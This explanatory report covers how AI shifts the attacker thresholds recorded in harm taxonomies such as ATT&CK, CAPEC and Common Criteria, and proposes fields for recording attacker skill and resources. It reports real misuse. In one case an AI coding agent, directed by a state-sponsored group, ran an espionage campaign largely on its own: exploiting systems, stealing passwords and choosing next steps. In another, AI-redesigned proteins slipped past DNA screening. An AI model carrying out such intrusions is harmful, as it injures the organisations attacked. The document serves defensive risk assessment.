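# Keeping harm taxonomies current as AI changes who can cause harm

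## What a harm taxonomy is and why its attacker thresholds move

A harm taxonomy is a structured list of kinds of harm, or of ways to cause harm, that people use to decide what to test, prevent or report. Each entry in the list has an identifier, a definition and usually other fields, such as how bad the harm would be or what sort of person could cause it.

Some of the lists that AI safety work relies on come from computer security. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what intruders try to achieve in computer systems and the techniques they use. The American non-profit MITRE compiles it mainly from public incident reports, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, scores the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, though the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page cautions that severity is not the same as risk. An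 AI risk repository is a database that collects and sorts the risks named in many separate lists. The one described on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page holds more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks and papers.

AI developers use such lists to choose which dangers to test their models for. Evaluators use them to find untested areas, and the people who run incident databases file each reported event under a category to track patterns over time. Governments borrow the categories for legal definitions. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US presidential order that has since been revoked, defined one class of powerful AI models partly by whether they could do harm by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To apply that test, an official has to know how hard it was for non-experts to obtain or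 use such weapons before the model existed.

### From an entry to a decision

Consider an entry for intrusion into a company network. Someone gets in from outside, finds accounts that work, moves from one machine to the next and copies out the files. Suppose that in early 2024 the maintainers recorded what this takes: one person proficient in information security, a few weeks, up to $10,000 and the person's own equipment. (The figures match the second-lowest of five attacker tiers that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, drew up for a different crime, the theft of AI models.)

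The maintainers have written down an attacker threshold, which is the least skill and resources someone needs to carry out a given harm with the tools available at a stated date. The date is part of the threshold because without it, a later reader cannot tell which tools the maintainers had in mind.

An attacker profile describes the skill, money, time, people and equipment a supposed attacker has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) breaks the profile into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A profile can describe anyone from a bored teenager to an intelligence service. The attacker threshold for a harm is the weakest profile with which an attacker could still cause it.

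*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one way to turn an entry in a harm taxonomy into a safeguard. The developer first lists who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and which of those tasks the model could help with. It then estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, compared with what the same people could do using existing tools. Next, the developer tests the model on the relevant tasks, and a red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to get past the model's safeguards. NIST advises developers to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the real attacker. If the results are bad enough, the developer trains the model to refuse, adds filters, limits who can use the model or withholds it.

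The assumed attacker matters at nearly all of these steps. If the entry reads "proficient in information security", evaluators will recruit proficient people and measure what the model adds for them, so the trial will miss untrained people who can now manage the same intrusion. Automated tests have the same weakness, though it is less visible. Evaluators must decide how many attempts a model gets before they count it as having failed. Zhang asks whether five or a hundred better matches the time and money an attacker can spend, a question nobody can answer without a profile of the attacker.

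### Attacker thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that obliges its developer to add safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that most capability thresholds for cyberattacks are in frontier safety policies, which are documents developers publish to state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the logic as "if-then". If a model reaches the threshold, the developer considers stronger safeguards and also judges whether the model, with those safeguards on, is safe enough to release or train further.

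Capability thresholds and attacker thresholds are easy to confuse because policies often describe a model's ability by the person it would help. Amazon's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its hacking threshold at a model that would help a "moderately skilled actor" find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. But a capability threshold is a rule that changes only when the developer rewrites it, while an attacker threshold is a fact about the world that changes whether or not anyone updates the taxonomy entry.

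The attacker threshold and the capability threshold can therefore change independently. If a criminal group publishes a free toolkit that breaks into a common brand of firewall, the attacker threshold for network intrusion may fall the same day, although no model has improved and no developer's policy applies. If a developer trains a model that can run an entire intrusion, discovers this in testing and keeps the model in-house, the model has crossed the capability threshold. But the attacker threshold stays the same for everyone outside the company, at least until someone steals the model or another developer releases one that is as good.

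Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model being assessed than with the baseline, which is the tools and knowledge assumed to be available without that model. If 5 in 100 untrained people can break into a practice network with a search engine and free software, and 20 in 100 can with a new model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Suppose that a year later 18 in 100 can do it with a freely downloadable model and 20 in 100 with the next commercial model. The commercial model's uplift is still 15 points against the original baseline, but only 2 against the updated one, which makes it look harmless.

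Developers disagree about which baseline to use. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes the trade-off. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it ignores changes in the world and can handicap a careful developer whose rivals are less careful. A moving baseline permits "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up without any single model appearing responsible. The choice is simpler for someone maintaining a taxonomy, because an attacker threshold has to count every tool that attackers can get. A finding of low uplift for the newest model is therefore no evidence that an old entry is still right, since the previous model may already have lowered the threshold.

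### How a model lowers an attacker threshold

Most serious harms come at the end of a chain of tasks, and NIST points out that a model may help with only some of them. A model that writes flawless phishing emails to trick employees into giving up their passwords does not change the network-intrusion entry if the attacker doesn't know what to do once inside the network. The threshold depends on the hardest step left, which is why NIST suggests looking for the "bottlenecks" that hold back a particular kind of attacker.

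A model can ease a bottleneck by supplying knowledge. The untrained intruder pastes in an error message and learns what it means, which accounts to look for and what to type next. NIST gives the example of a model that reliably coaches a non-expert through each phase of an attack. The person still does everything by hand, probably slowly, so the entry's skill requirement falls while its time requirement stays the same or rises.

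An attacker needs less skill and less time when an AI model does the work itself instead of explaining how to do it. An AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it run commands and see the results, can search a network, try passwords and copy files while its user understands little of what is happening. Only people with technical knowledge used to be able to carry out the steps that follow a break-in, but Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that AI can now perform them for less sophisticated attackers. Tests in which people ask a chatbot for advice can therefore miss what an agent would do unaided.

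A large intrusion may also require several people: one to write the malicious software, another to run the servers, a third to work inside the victim's network, and one to coordinate them. Recruiting them takes contacts and money, and any recruit could become an informer. A model that fills several of these roles and passes the results of each stage to the next replaces both the group and the coordination. A taxonomy entry that records only skill will miss this change. If a lone expert can now do what once took a team of five, the attacker threshold has fallen even though the expert is no more skilled than before.

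Much of the help AI gives attackers does not change the threshold. NIST gives a simple example. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 25% more of them (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If only people who were already capable benefit, harm rises by perhaps a quarter and the entry's threshold is still correct. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables novices. Only enabling novices would change who can cause the harm. Both could be happening at once, and a taxonomy with one field for "AI makes this worse" cannot record them separately.

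Attempts can also rise much faster than successes. The model of cyber harm in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes that AI will lead less skilled people to try the most difficult intrusions and that most of them will fail. The definition depends on whether someone "can carry out" the harm, so until the maintainers choose a success rate, they can't tell whether the attacker threshold has fallen when one untrained person in a thousand succeeds.

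### Price and release conditions

An ability that only a few people can use lowers the threshold only for them. A model's release conditions are who can use it and under what controls. The developer may keep the model for internal use, open it only to vetted users, host it for customers to query, or make its weights free to download. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

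While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, tighten filters, close accounts or switch the model off. Zhang explains that the developer loses these controls once people download the weights. They can copy and alter the model, train away its refusals and run it unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall it. An attacker threshold that fell because of a hosted model might therefore rise again if the provider blocks the misuse, but one that fell because of a downloadable model will not rise unless defences improve. It would help for maintainers to note which kind of model an entry's value depends on.

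Price limits who can carry out an attack, much as skill does. Suppose an agent can break into the company's network but uses $50,000 of computing to do it. The attack now takes far less skill, but most would-be intruders still can't afford it. If a cheaper model then does the same job for $50, far more people can carry out the attack, even though no new ability has appeared. Criminal resale also reduces the skill an attacker needs. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the international report, mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI attack tools, so buyers don't need to know how to set one up.

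Abilities that first appear in expensive, closed models tend to reach cheap, downloadable ones later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that scientists broadly expect hacking ability on the level of Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from general release over cybersecurity concerns, to spread and cause disruption within months, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards. The first appearance of an ability in a restricted model is therefore a useful early warning that the taxonomy's entry, which may still be accurate that day, will probably soon be out of date.

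### Wrong values and wrong categories

An entry is stale when it is no longer accurate but people still rely on it. This can happen because a recorded value has become wrong. For example, the network-intrusion entry might still list proficiency in information security as the required skill when a novice with an AI model can now carry out the attack. The entry's definition and place in the list are still correct, so the maintainers need to measure the required skill again, change that one field and update its date.

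Sometimes the outdated value is an unwritten assumption. Security teams have traditionally judged how dangerous an attacker is partly by how many different techniques the attacker uses, assuming that a wide range takes skill. That reasoning weakens once a model can supply the techniques. Because no field in the taxonomy records the assumption, teams can keep relying on it long after the taxonomy looks up to date.

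The other failure is that the categories no longer fit what attackers do. Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking onto ATT&CK, and points out that the catalogue has no identifier for an AI agent that orchestrates an attack, deciding what to do next and doing it with little human input. An analyst can file each of the agent's actions under an existing technique but has nowhere to record that software chose and ordered them. The maintainers have to add an entry, split an old one or introduce a new field, because changing "expert" to "novice" will not fix this. They then have to work out how records filed under the old scheme relate to the new one.

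The two failures are also found in different ways. A wrong value shows up when somebody repeats the measurement with current tools. Categories that no longer fit show up in incident reports that analysts struggle to file or, more awkwardly, in reports they file easily under categories that leave out the most important fact about the attack.

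## Cases in which taxonomies went stale

When Anthropic used ATT&CK to classify a year of malicious hacking, it found that one of the framework's assumptions about attackers no longer held and that one kind of behaviour had no category. The skill ratings in two other MITRE lists, PRE-ATT&CK and CAPEC, simply weren't kept up to date. The lists that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders failed because AI tools can redesign a hazard so that it no longer resembles anything on them.

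### A year of AI-assisted hacking, filed under ATT&CK

ATT&CK groups intruders' techniques, such as phishing (T1566), under tactics, which are their aims at each stage of an attack. It has no field for how much skill a technique takes, so security teams have often counted techniques to gauge skill. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the use of 16 techniques might have pointed to a skilled and well-funded operation five years ago.

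The three authors, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude in malicious hacking. They summarised what each user had done, picked out the actions in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned that year, chosen because it had enough detail to map them. The percentages may therefore not hold for attackers who left fewer traces, let alone for those who use another company's model or run their own.

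Guru and colleagues also gave every account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It combines the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential damage. ARiES adds these components, unlike traditional risk formulas, which multiply threat, vulnerability and impact and so give a risk of zero if any one of them is zero.

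Suppose a beginner playing with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself between computers. Intent is 0, but the model's contribution and the possible damage are both 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. (These numbers and the equal weights below are only illustrative.) Multiplying the three scores gives 0, so nobody looks at the case again, while averaging them gives 0.6, or 60 out of 100, so an investigator probably does look. The same goes for someone who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. The drawback of averaging is that a high score doesn't mean an attack is likely to succeed. ARiES measures how much a case should worry a defender, which is different from the attacker threshold.

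Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. Their use of Claude shifted towards the later stages of an attack between the first six months of the year and the second. Its use to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

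The scores changed far more, with the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rising from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better models could also explain some of it, because the ARiES score includes the model's contribution. Nobody outside Anthropic has a record of these accounts to check the score against. The shift in techniques is somewhat reassuring because it doesn't depend on the score and points the same way, but it is much smaller. Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but shares of a hand-picked sample can't show that.

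### How the mismatch came to light

Counting techniques no longer worked as a way to identify the most dangerous accounts, which mostly weren't the ones with the most techniques. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that only about 7% of the variation in one measure goes along with the other (0.27 squared).

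Technical sophistication did little better. It is itself part of ARiES, so Guru and colleagues took it out before comparing it with the remaining components, and found a correlation of 0.28. The ranking of accounts hardly changed without it, and the top six stayed in the same order. (That would also happen if sophistication carried little weight in the score to begin with.)

The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the least skilled attackers averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. This comparison is probably the study's most useful for anyone maintaining a taxonomy, because it doesn't rely on the risk score. With a gap of only about four, the number of techniques no longer distinguishes beginners from experts in practice. But the study counts what people used Claude for, and someone can ask for help with 16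 techniques and fail at most of them, so the comparison doesn't prove that the beginners' attacks worked.

The tasks that attackers used Claude for were a better indicator of risk. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique predicted risk nearly as well. But Anthropic expects this signal to fade too, because a growing number of attackers are using AI for lateral movement.

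The case that fits existing harm taxonomies worst is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and describes it as state-sponsored. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a machine set up for security testing and connected it to freely available hacking tools. Claude then did much of the hacking, including running commands, exploiting vulnerabilities, stealing passwords and deciding what to do next. People stepped in at only a few important points. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

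The campaign looks ordinary on ATT&CK. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. But its ARiES score was 100, the maximum. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, meaning that the group had an AI agent link the stages of the attack. That is plausible, but the score can't confirm it, because a state-sponsored group with real government victims would rate highly on threat profile and impact however it had organised the work. The description of the campaign is better evidence, because in it software did a job that used to need a team of skilled people.

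An analyst who had only the ATT&CK record would miss that AI orchestrated the attack. The record includes logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting remote services and packing up the collected data. This is accurate, but it would also accurately describe a human team working by hand over several months. Without an identifier for AI orchestration, the analyst cannot record the difference.

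All 13,873 observations matched an existing ATT&CK category, so analysts wouldn't have noticed the gap by finding reports they couldn't classify, either. The method made this likely, because the team broke each summary into separate actions, and ATT&CK has a category for almost any single action an intruder takes.

Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ones and describe how an attacker combines techniques, including how much the attacker leaves to the software. Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE and meanwhile developing its own ways to detect behaviour that ATT&CK can't represent, such as an agent carrying out many steps by itself. MITRE has kept adding techniques of the usual kind. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, which compares version 18 with version 19, includes a new entry for hiding malicious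 code in invisible text characters. The addition is sensible, but it describes another technique without indicating who or what is directing the attack.

### Difficulty ratings in PRE-ATT&CK

MITRE once tried to record how hard techniques were. PRE-ATT&CK was a companion catalogue of what attackers do before they break in, such as choosing a target, researching its staff, renting servers and building malware. The entries in its data file, *Pre Attack*, have a field called "Difficulty for the Adversary" that contains Yes or No and a short explanation.

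The field is confusing even without considering AI. "Yes" should mean that a technique is difficult, but the explanations show that it usually means the technique is easy. Buying a domain name and searching through a company's rubbish both get a Yes. Obtaining fake security certificates gets a No, with the explanation that it usually takes sophisticated skills and is traditionally the work of nation states. Some answers contradict their explanations. The entry on disguising communications with cryptography has a Yes, followed by the comment that the known approaches "require sophisticated knowledge, infrastructure, and funding". One explanation describes the difficulty as becoming "1" in harder circumstances, which suggests that the field once held a number and lost its meaning in a conversion.

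The No ratings also cover very different obstacles. Hiding malware on a victim's computer can take advanced knowledge, while finding out who in a company can authorise large payments takes a lot of research. Testing a building's physical security means going there and perhaps being filmed. AI can supply much of the knowledge and do much of the research, but it can't visit the building for the attacker. Because each rating is only a Yes or a No, a maintainer has to read every explanation to tell which ratings a new model puts in doubt.

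Several of those explanations now look out of date. The entry on finding people with special authority rates the job as hard because it involves "an intensive research process". An AI agent with web access can do much of that reading unattended. Looking for blind spots in a target's security products is also rated as hard, because it could take an unlimited amount of work with no certain return. That reason is weaker when software does the work instead of a person.

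The ratings based on expertise are probably out of date too, though the evidence is indirect. MITRE rates both creating custom malware and hiding it on a victim's machine as hard. Two thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's sample used Claude to develop malware, and about the same share used it to disguise files or code. These figures don't measure how many of the users could have done this without Claude, or how much of the malware worked, so they are a good reason to measure the difficulty again but not enough to set a new rating.

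Techniques can also become harder. The entry on logging in with stolen or default passwords is rated Yes, although according to its explanation the technique is getting harder as more organisations ask for a second proof of identity. The rating has only two possible values, so it can't show this gradual change. The ratings are also undated.

MITRE retired PRE-ATT&CK in October 2020. According to MITRE's *Archived Changelog*, it moved the content into two new tactics in the main ATT&CK catalogue and marked all the old entries as deprecated. The notice on one of them, in MITRE's *Attack Pattern* data file, links to the replacement and to a preserved copy of the old page. The only reason the changelog gives for the move is reorganisation. It doesn't mention the difficulty ratings, and there is no sign that anyone had checked them and found them wrong.

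Dropping the field removed the risk that someone would rely on an old rating, but it also left ATT&CK users to judge for themselves how much skill an attack takes. One way to do that is to count techniques, which failed on Anthropic's accounts.

### Skill ratings in CAPEC

MITRE's other attempt, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), is a public catalogue of ways to attack software and hardware, and it is still online. Its entries can have a "Skills Required" field, which gives a level such as Medium or High and a reason for it, and a separate "Resources Required" field. Of the lists discussed here, CAPEC comes closest to recording an attacker threshold.

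CAPEC has also not been updated for nearly four years. MITRE's *News & Events* page announced version 3.9, with 559 attack patterns, on 24 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The page for MITRE's *CAPEC List Version 3.9* still describes it as the latest version, so every skill rating in the catalogue dates from before nearly all the AI models that attackers now use. People relied on the list. In 2022 MITRE reported that a security company, Strobes Security, was using CAPEC to keep its threat data up to date, and that a lecturer in Milan was teaching with it.

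Releases had been frequent until then. The three between February 2022 and January 2023 updated 160, 214 and 56 attack patterns. But much of the work was rewriting descriptions, setting out the steps of attacks and linking CAPEC to other catalogues, none of which requires checking whether an attack has become easier.

MITRE's *CAPEC-97*, the entry for cryptanalysis (breaking codes without the key), rates the skill required as High because cryptanalysis generally takes "a very significant level of understanding of mathematics and computation". The entry dates from June 2014. Its change history lists six later revisions, the last in September 2022, to the description, examples, mitigations and links to other lists, but none to the skill field. A reader who sees the 2022 date could easily think that someone had confirmed the rating then. AI also undermines this kind of reason for a High rating,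 because an attacker needs the mathematics done but doesn't necessarily need to understand it.

A related entry, on breaking the encryption of mobile phone traffic, mixes up skill and money. MITRE rates the required skill as Medium, but its explanation begins with attackers' ability to rent time on commercial supercomputers, which is a matter of budget. If the rental price fell by 90%, a maintainer couldn't tell whether "Medium" should change, because the rating doesn't separate what attackers must know from what they can pay for.

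The maintainers sometimes revisited skill ratings. For example, the change history of the spear phishing entry from MITRE (2014) shows an update to the skill field in August 2017. Spear phishing means sending a deceptive message written for a particular person, and a language model can now write one from a few facts about the target. The maintainers couldn't have taken that into account in 2017.

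Nobody seems to have announced that CAPEC's ratings were out of date, and MITRE has published no correction. Anyone comparing the release date with the change histories could have spotted the problem. Organisations that still use old versions of CVSS are in a similar position, but they can move to a newer one.

### Lists that recognise biological hazards by name or sequence

Many of the companies that make DNA to order for laboratories check what customers order. Governments publish lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins by name, and screening software compares each order with known genetic sequences from the listed hazards. If the match is close enough, a person reviews the order. The software therefore uses similarity to a known sequence as a stand-in for danger.

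That worked reasonably well while most dangerous sequences came from nature or were close copies of natural ones. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes and functions. Finding such alternatives used to take considerable expertise, but AI protein design tools, which biologists use to develop medicines and industrial enzymes, can now propose them in large numbers.

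*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) found that the DNA screening tools then in use could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. The researchers then worked with the tools' providers on software updates, which greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work like the originals. The providers had deployed updates by the time the paper appeared.

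The study used computer predictions, so it doesn't show that any of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. Someone who orders a piece of DNA is also still far from causing harm with it, because the later steps take laboratory skill and equipment. The result is therefore little evidence of how far the attacker threshold for a biological attack has fallen, but it does show that one of the barriers assumed in that threshold was weaker than people thought.

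The fix had to change how the software decides whether an order belongs under an existing entry. Adding more names to the lists would not have worked, because the original toxin was already listed and it has far too many possible variants to list individually.

### Which signs came first

The skill ratings in PRE-ATT&CK and CAPEC are wrong values, or at least nobody has good reason to trust them. DNA screening had a category problem, because the rule for what counted as a listed hazard let redesigned versions through. Anthropic's study contains both kinds of problem. The unwritten belief about technique counts was a wrong value, and the missing identifier for AI orchestration was a gap in the categories.

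The earliest sign that CAPEC's skill ratings might be out of date was their age. By the middle of 2023, a maintainer could have seen that the ratings were older than the language models that were spreading quickly. Comparing dates this way requires no data about attacks, but it doesn't show which ratings are wrong or by how much.

Researchers set out to defeat DNA screening software before an attacker did. They found a weakness and helped repair it, but they first had to suspect that similarity to known threats was a poor guide to danger.

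ATT&CK's gap became visible only after a serious attack. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025 and published its study of the 832 accounts about seven months later. The campaign was obviously dangerous but looked ordinary on ATT&CK, which gave a reason to doubt technique counts. The study's statistics then made it clear that the counts had stopped working in general.

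## Choosing the fields that record skill and resources

PRE-ATT&CK recorded every kind of difficulty as a Yes or a No, and CAPEC sometimes rated skill by what an attacker could afford. To avoid both mistakes, a maintainer has to decide whether to record what a harm requires or what an attacker has, whether to use one scale or several fields, and whether to define the levels in words or by things someone can check. Several existing schemes are worth borrowing from, but their designers built them for other purposes, and none fits a harm taxonomy without changes.

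### What the harm requires and what the attacker has

An attacker threshold describes a harm by what it takes to cause it, for example that breaking into a certain kind of network takes one proficient person a few weeks. The threshold is only useful if people can compare it with the attackers they worry about, such as a group of five people with some rented servers.

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that security teams use to exchange reports of attacks, has separate fields for an attacker's skill and resources. The standards body OASIS (2025) maintains STIX and issued draft corrections to version 2.1 in April 2025. The skill field has seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, a copy of the version 2.0 text, defines "none" as a complete novice and "strategic" as someone who can plant vulnerabilities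 in products through their supply chain. Resources have their own field because an attacker with little skill may still have the backing of an organised crime ring.

That separation is worth copying, but the skill field can't record the minimum skill an attack requires. If an expert breaks in with a phishing kit that any novice could have used, the analyst writes "expert", and the record doesn't show that the attack was easy.

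Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, uses a single scale called "attack potential". Evaluators work out how much attack potential a flaw requires and compare it with that of the people the product is supposed to keep out. The levels are basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high. In one grade of evaluation in its *CEM:2022* (2022), the product fails if an attacker below enhanced-basic can exploit any flaw in it. Evaluators still report flaws that require enhanced-basic or higher as "residual vulnerabilities".

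In its 2024 report on the theft of AI models, RAND defined five levels of attacker and asked experts to rate how feasible each of 38 attack methods was at each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary security. RAND counted a method as feasible for a level if it scored above 1. The scores give a more accurate picture than a single threshold, because the chance of success usually rises gradually with skill and money. But they require 190 expert judgements, which is a lot for a small team to repeat whenever a new model comes out.

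For most taxonomies, the Common Criteria arrangement is the better one to adapt. The maintainers record what an attack requires in its entry, keep attacker profiles in a separate list, and use the same fields and units for both. They change the entry when a new model makes the attack easier, and change a criminal group's profile when the group acquires more money.

### One ladder

RAND's five operational capacity (OC) levels combine people, time, budget and infrastructure. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how to protect AI research secrets.

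| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own equipment for attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but already has access |
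| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

Attackers at each level can do everything that attackers at lower levels can. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, numbers and access, but it wanted levels that AI companies could match to levels of security. Ordering the levels this way is convenient because there is always a single lowest level at which attackers can do a given thing.

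RAND put a disgruntled employee and a ten-person criminal gang in the same category, OC3, because defending against either takes a similar investment. That grouping is sensible for a security team, but an entry that records only "OC3" can't show when AI affects the two differently. For example, a model that writes malicious software could transform what the employee can do while adding little to what the gang can do.

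AI causes a more serious problem with the wording. An operation belongs to OC3 if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" ten professionals working for several months. A novice whose AI agent does the work of those ten people therefore runs an OC3 operation, despite having an OC1 budget and no colleagues. If AI made far more people able to mount an OC3 operation, an entry that requires OC3 would still be correct, and nobody would see a reason to revise it. Maintainers who want to use the ladder should add a rule that the levels describe people and resources before any help from AI.

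*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adapts RAND's ladder to attacks on the general public and ordinary companies. Its five attacker tiers run from AT1, for low-skill attackers who make huge numbers of attempts, to AT5, for those at the level of a state. The paper illustrates the tiers with kinds of attack:

| Tier | Example | Assumed success rate before AI | Assumed harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|
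| AT1 | Phishing for passwords | 10% | $10,000 |
| AT2 | Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | 20% | $550,000 |
| AT3 | Ransomware against large companies | 50% | $4 million |
| AT4 | Chains of previously unknown flaws used against well-defended organisations | 20% | $50 million |
| AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 10% | $3 billion |

These values are assumptions, not measurements, and the full set was scaled so that the harms add up to $500 billion a year. They are more useful for showing what happens when one label describes both an attacker and an attack. The AT4 row gives the less skilled newcomers whom AI attracts a success rate of 1% instead of 20%. A low-skill attacker who attempts an AT4 attack belongs to two tiers, one for the attacker and one for the attack. Separate fields for what the attack requires and what the attacker has make it easy to record that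 the attack requires a lot of skill and resources and that most of the newcomers lack them.

The paper also gives a good reason to keep attacker profiles. How much a safeguard helps depends on who is attacking, so it can't be judged from the requirement alone. The paper assumes that restricting a model to vetted customers cuts AT1 attackers' use to a thousandth of what it would be with public access, but cuts AT5 attackers' use only to about a tenth, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

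### Several factors added into a score

Common Criteria evaluators rate five factors separately and then add up the points. The points here come from version 3.1 of the method, which preceded the 2022 edition.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 |
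| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access to the target | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means that the attack requires basic attack potential, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and anything above that is beyond high. (Anyone doing an official rating should use the current tables and check Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), which runs to 263 pages.)

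Suppose an expert needs a month to find and exploit a flaw in a firewall. The expert works from public documentation, can easily buy one of the firewalls to practise on, and needs only an ordinary computer. The total is 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, so the attack requires enhanced-basic potential and the flaw doesn't make the product fail the evaluation described above. Then suppose a new model lets a proficient person do the same in a week. The total falls to 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, which is basic, so the product fails even though it hasn't changed.

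This is a neat way to turn a change in attackers' tools into a decision. But if the model only cuts the expert's time from a month to a week, the total is 1 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 8, which is also basic. Both models move the flaw across the same threshold, even though this one still leaves the attack to experts and the other lets new people attack. The sum also treats time and expertise as interchangeable. A proficient person with two months scores 7 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, the same as the expert with one.

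Common Criteria partly deals with this by having evaluators report the five underlying values as well as the points. A taxonomy that uses a score should do the same and name the table it used. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, contrasts the general tables with the ones smart-card evaluators use. A smart card with a total of 18 counts as resistant only to basic attackers, but under the general table a product with the same total also counts as resistant to enhanced-basic attackers.

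The smart-card method also rates the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of carrying it out, whereas the general method combines the two. Harm taxonomies would benefit from this split. A criminal might need an expensive model to find a flaw, but once somebody has published a working exploit, the next attacker doesn't need the model.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's matrix, published in June 2026, keeps the attributes separate and does not add them into a total. Each tier has a code made of a letter and a number, such as F3 for the third tier of financial capacity.

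| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: technical sophistication with AI | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces | Intermediate: sets up and controls their own model | Advanced: builds workflows and infrastructure around models | Expert: alters a model's weights | Pioneer: redefines what people think possible |
| P: prior knowledge of the field | Uninformed: lacks relevant knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Educated: has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Skilled: carries out the work and fixes problems alone | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery, innovates |
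| C: organisational capacity | Siloed: one person or a cluster of two to four, doing everything | Group: about 4–12 people, informal leadership | Specialised: 12–30 people, defined roles | Structured: 30–100 people, central command | Institutional: 100 or more people, formal knowledge management |
| I: operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: own purpose-built infrastructure | Extensive: large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
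| F: financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
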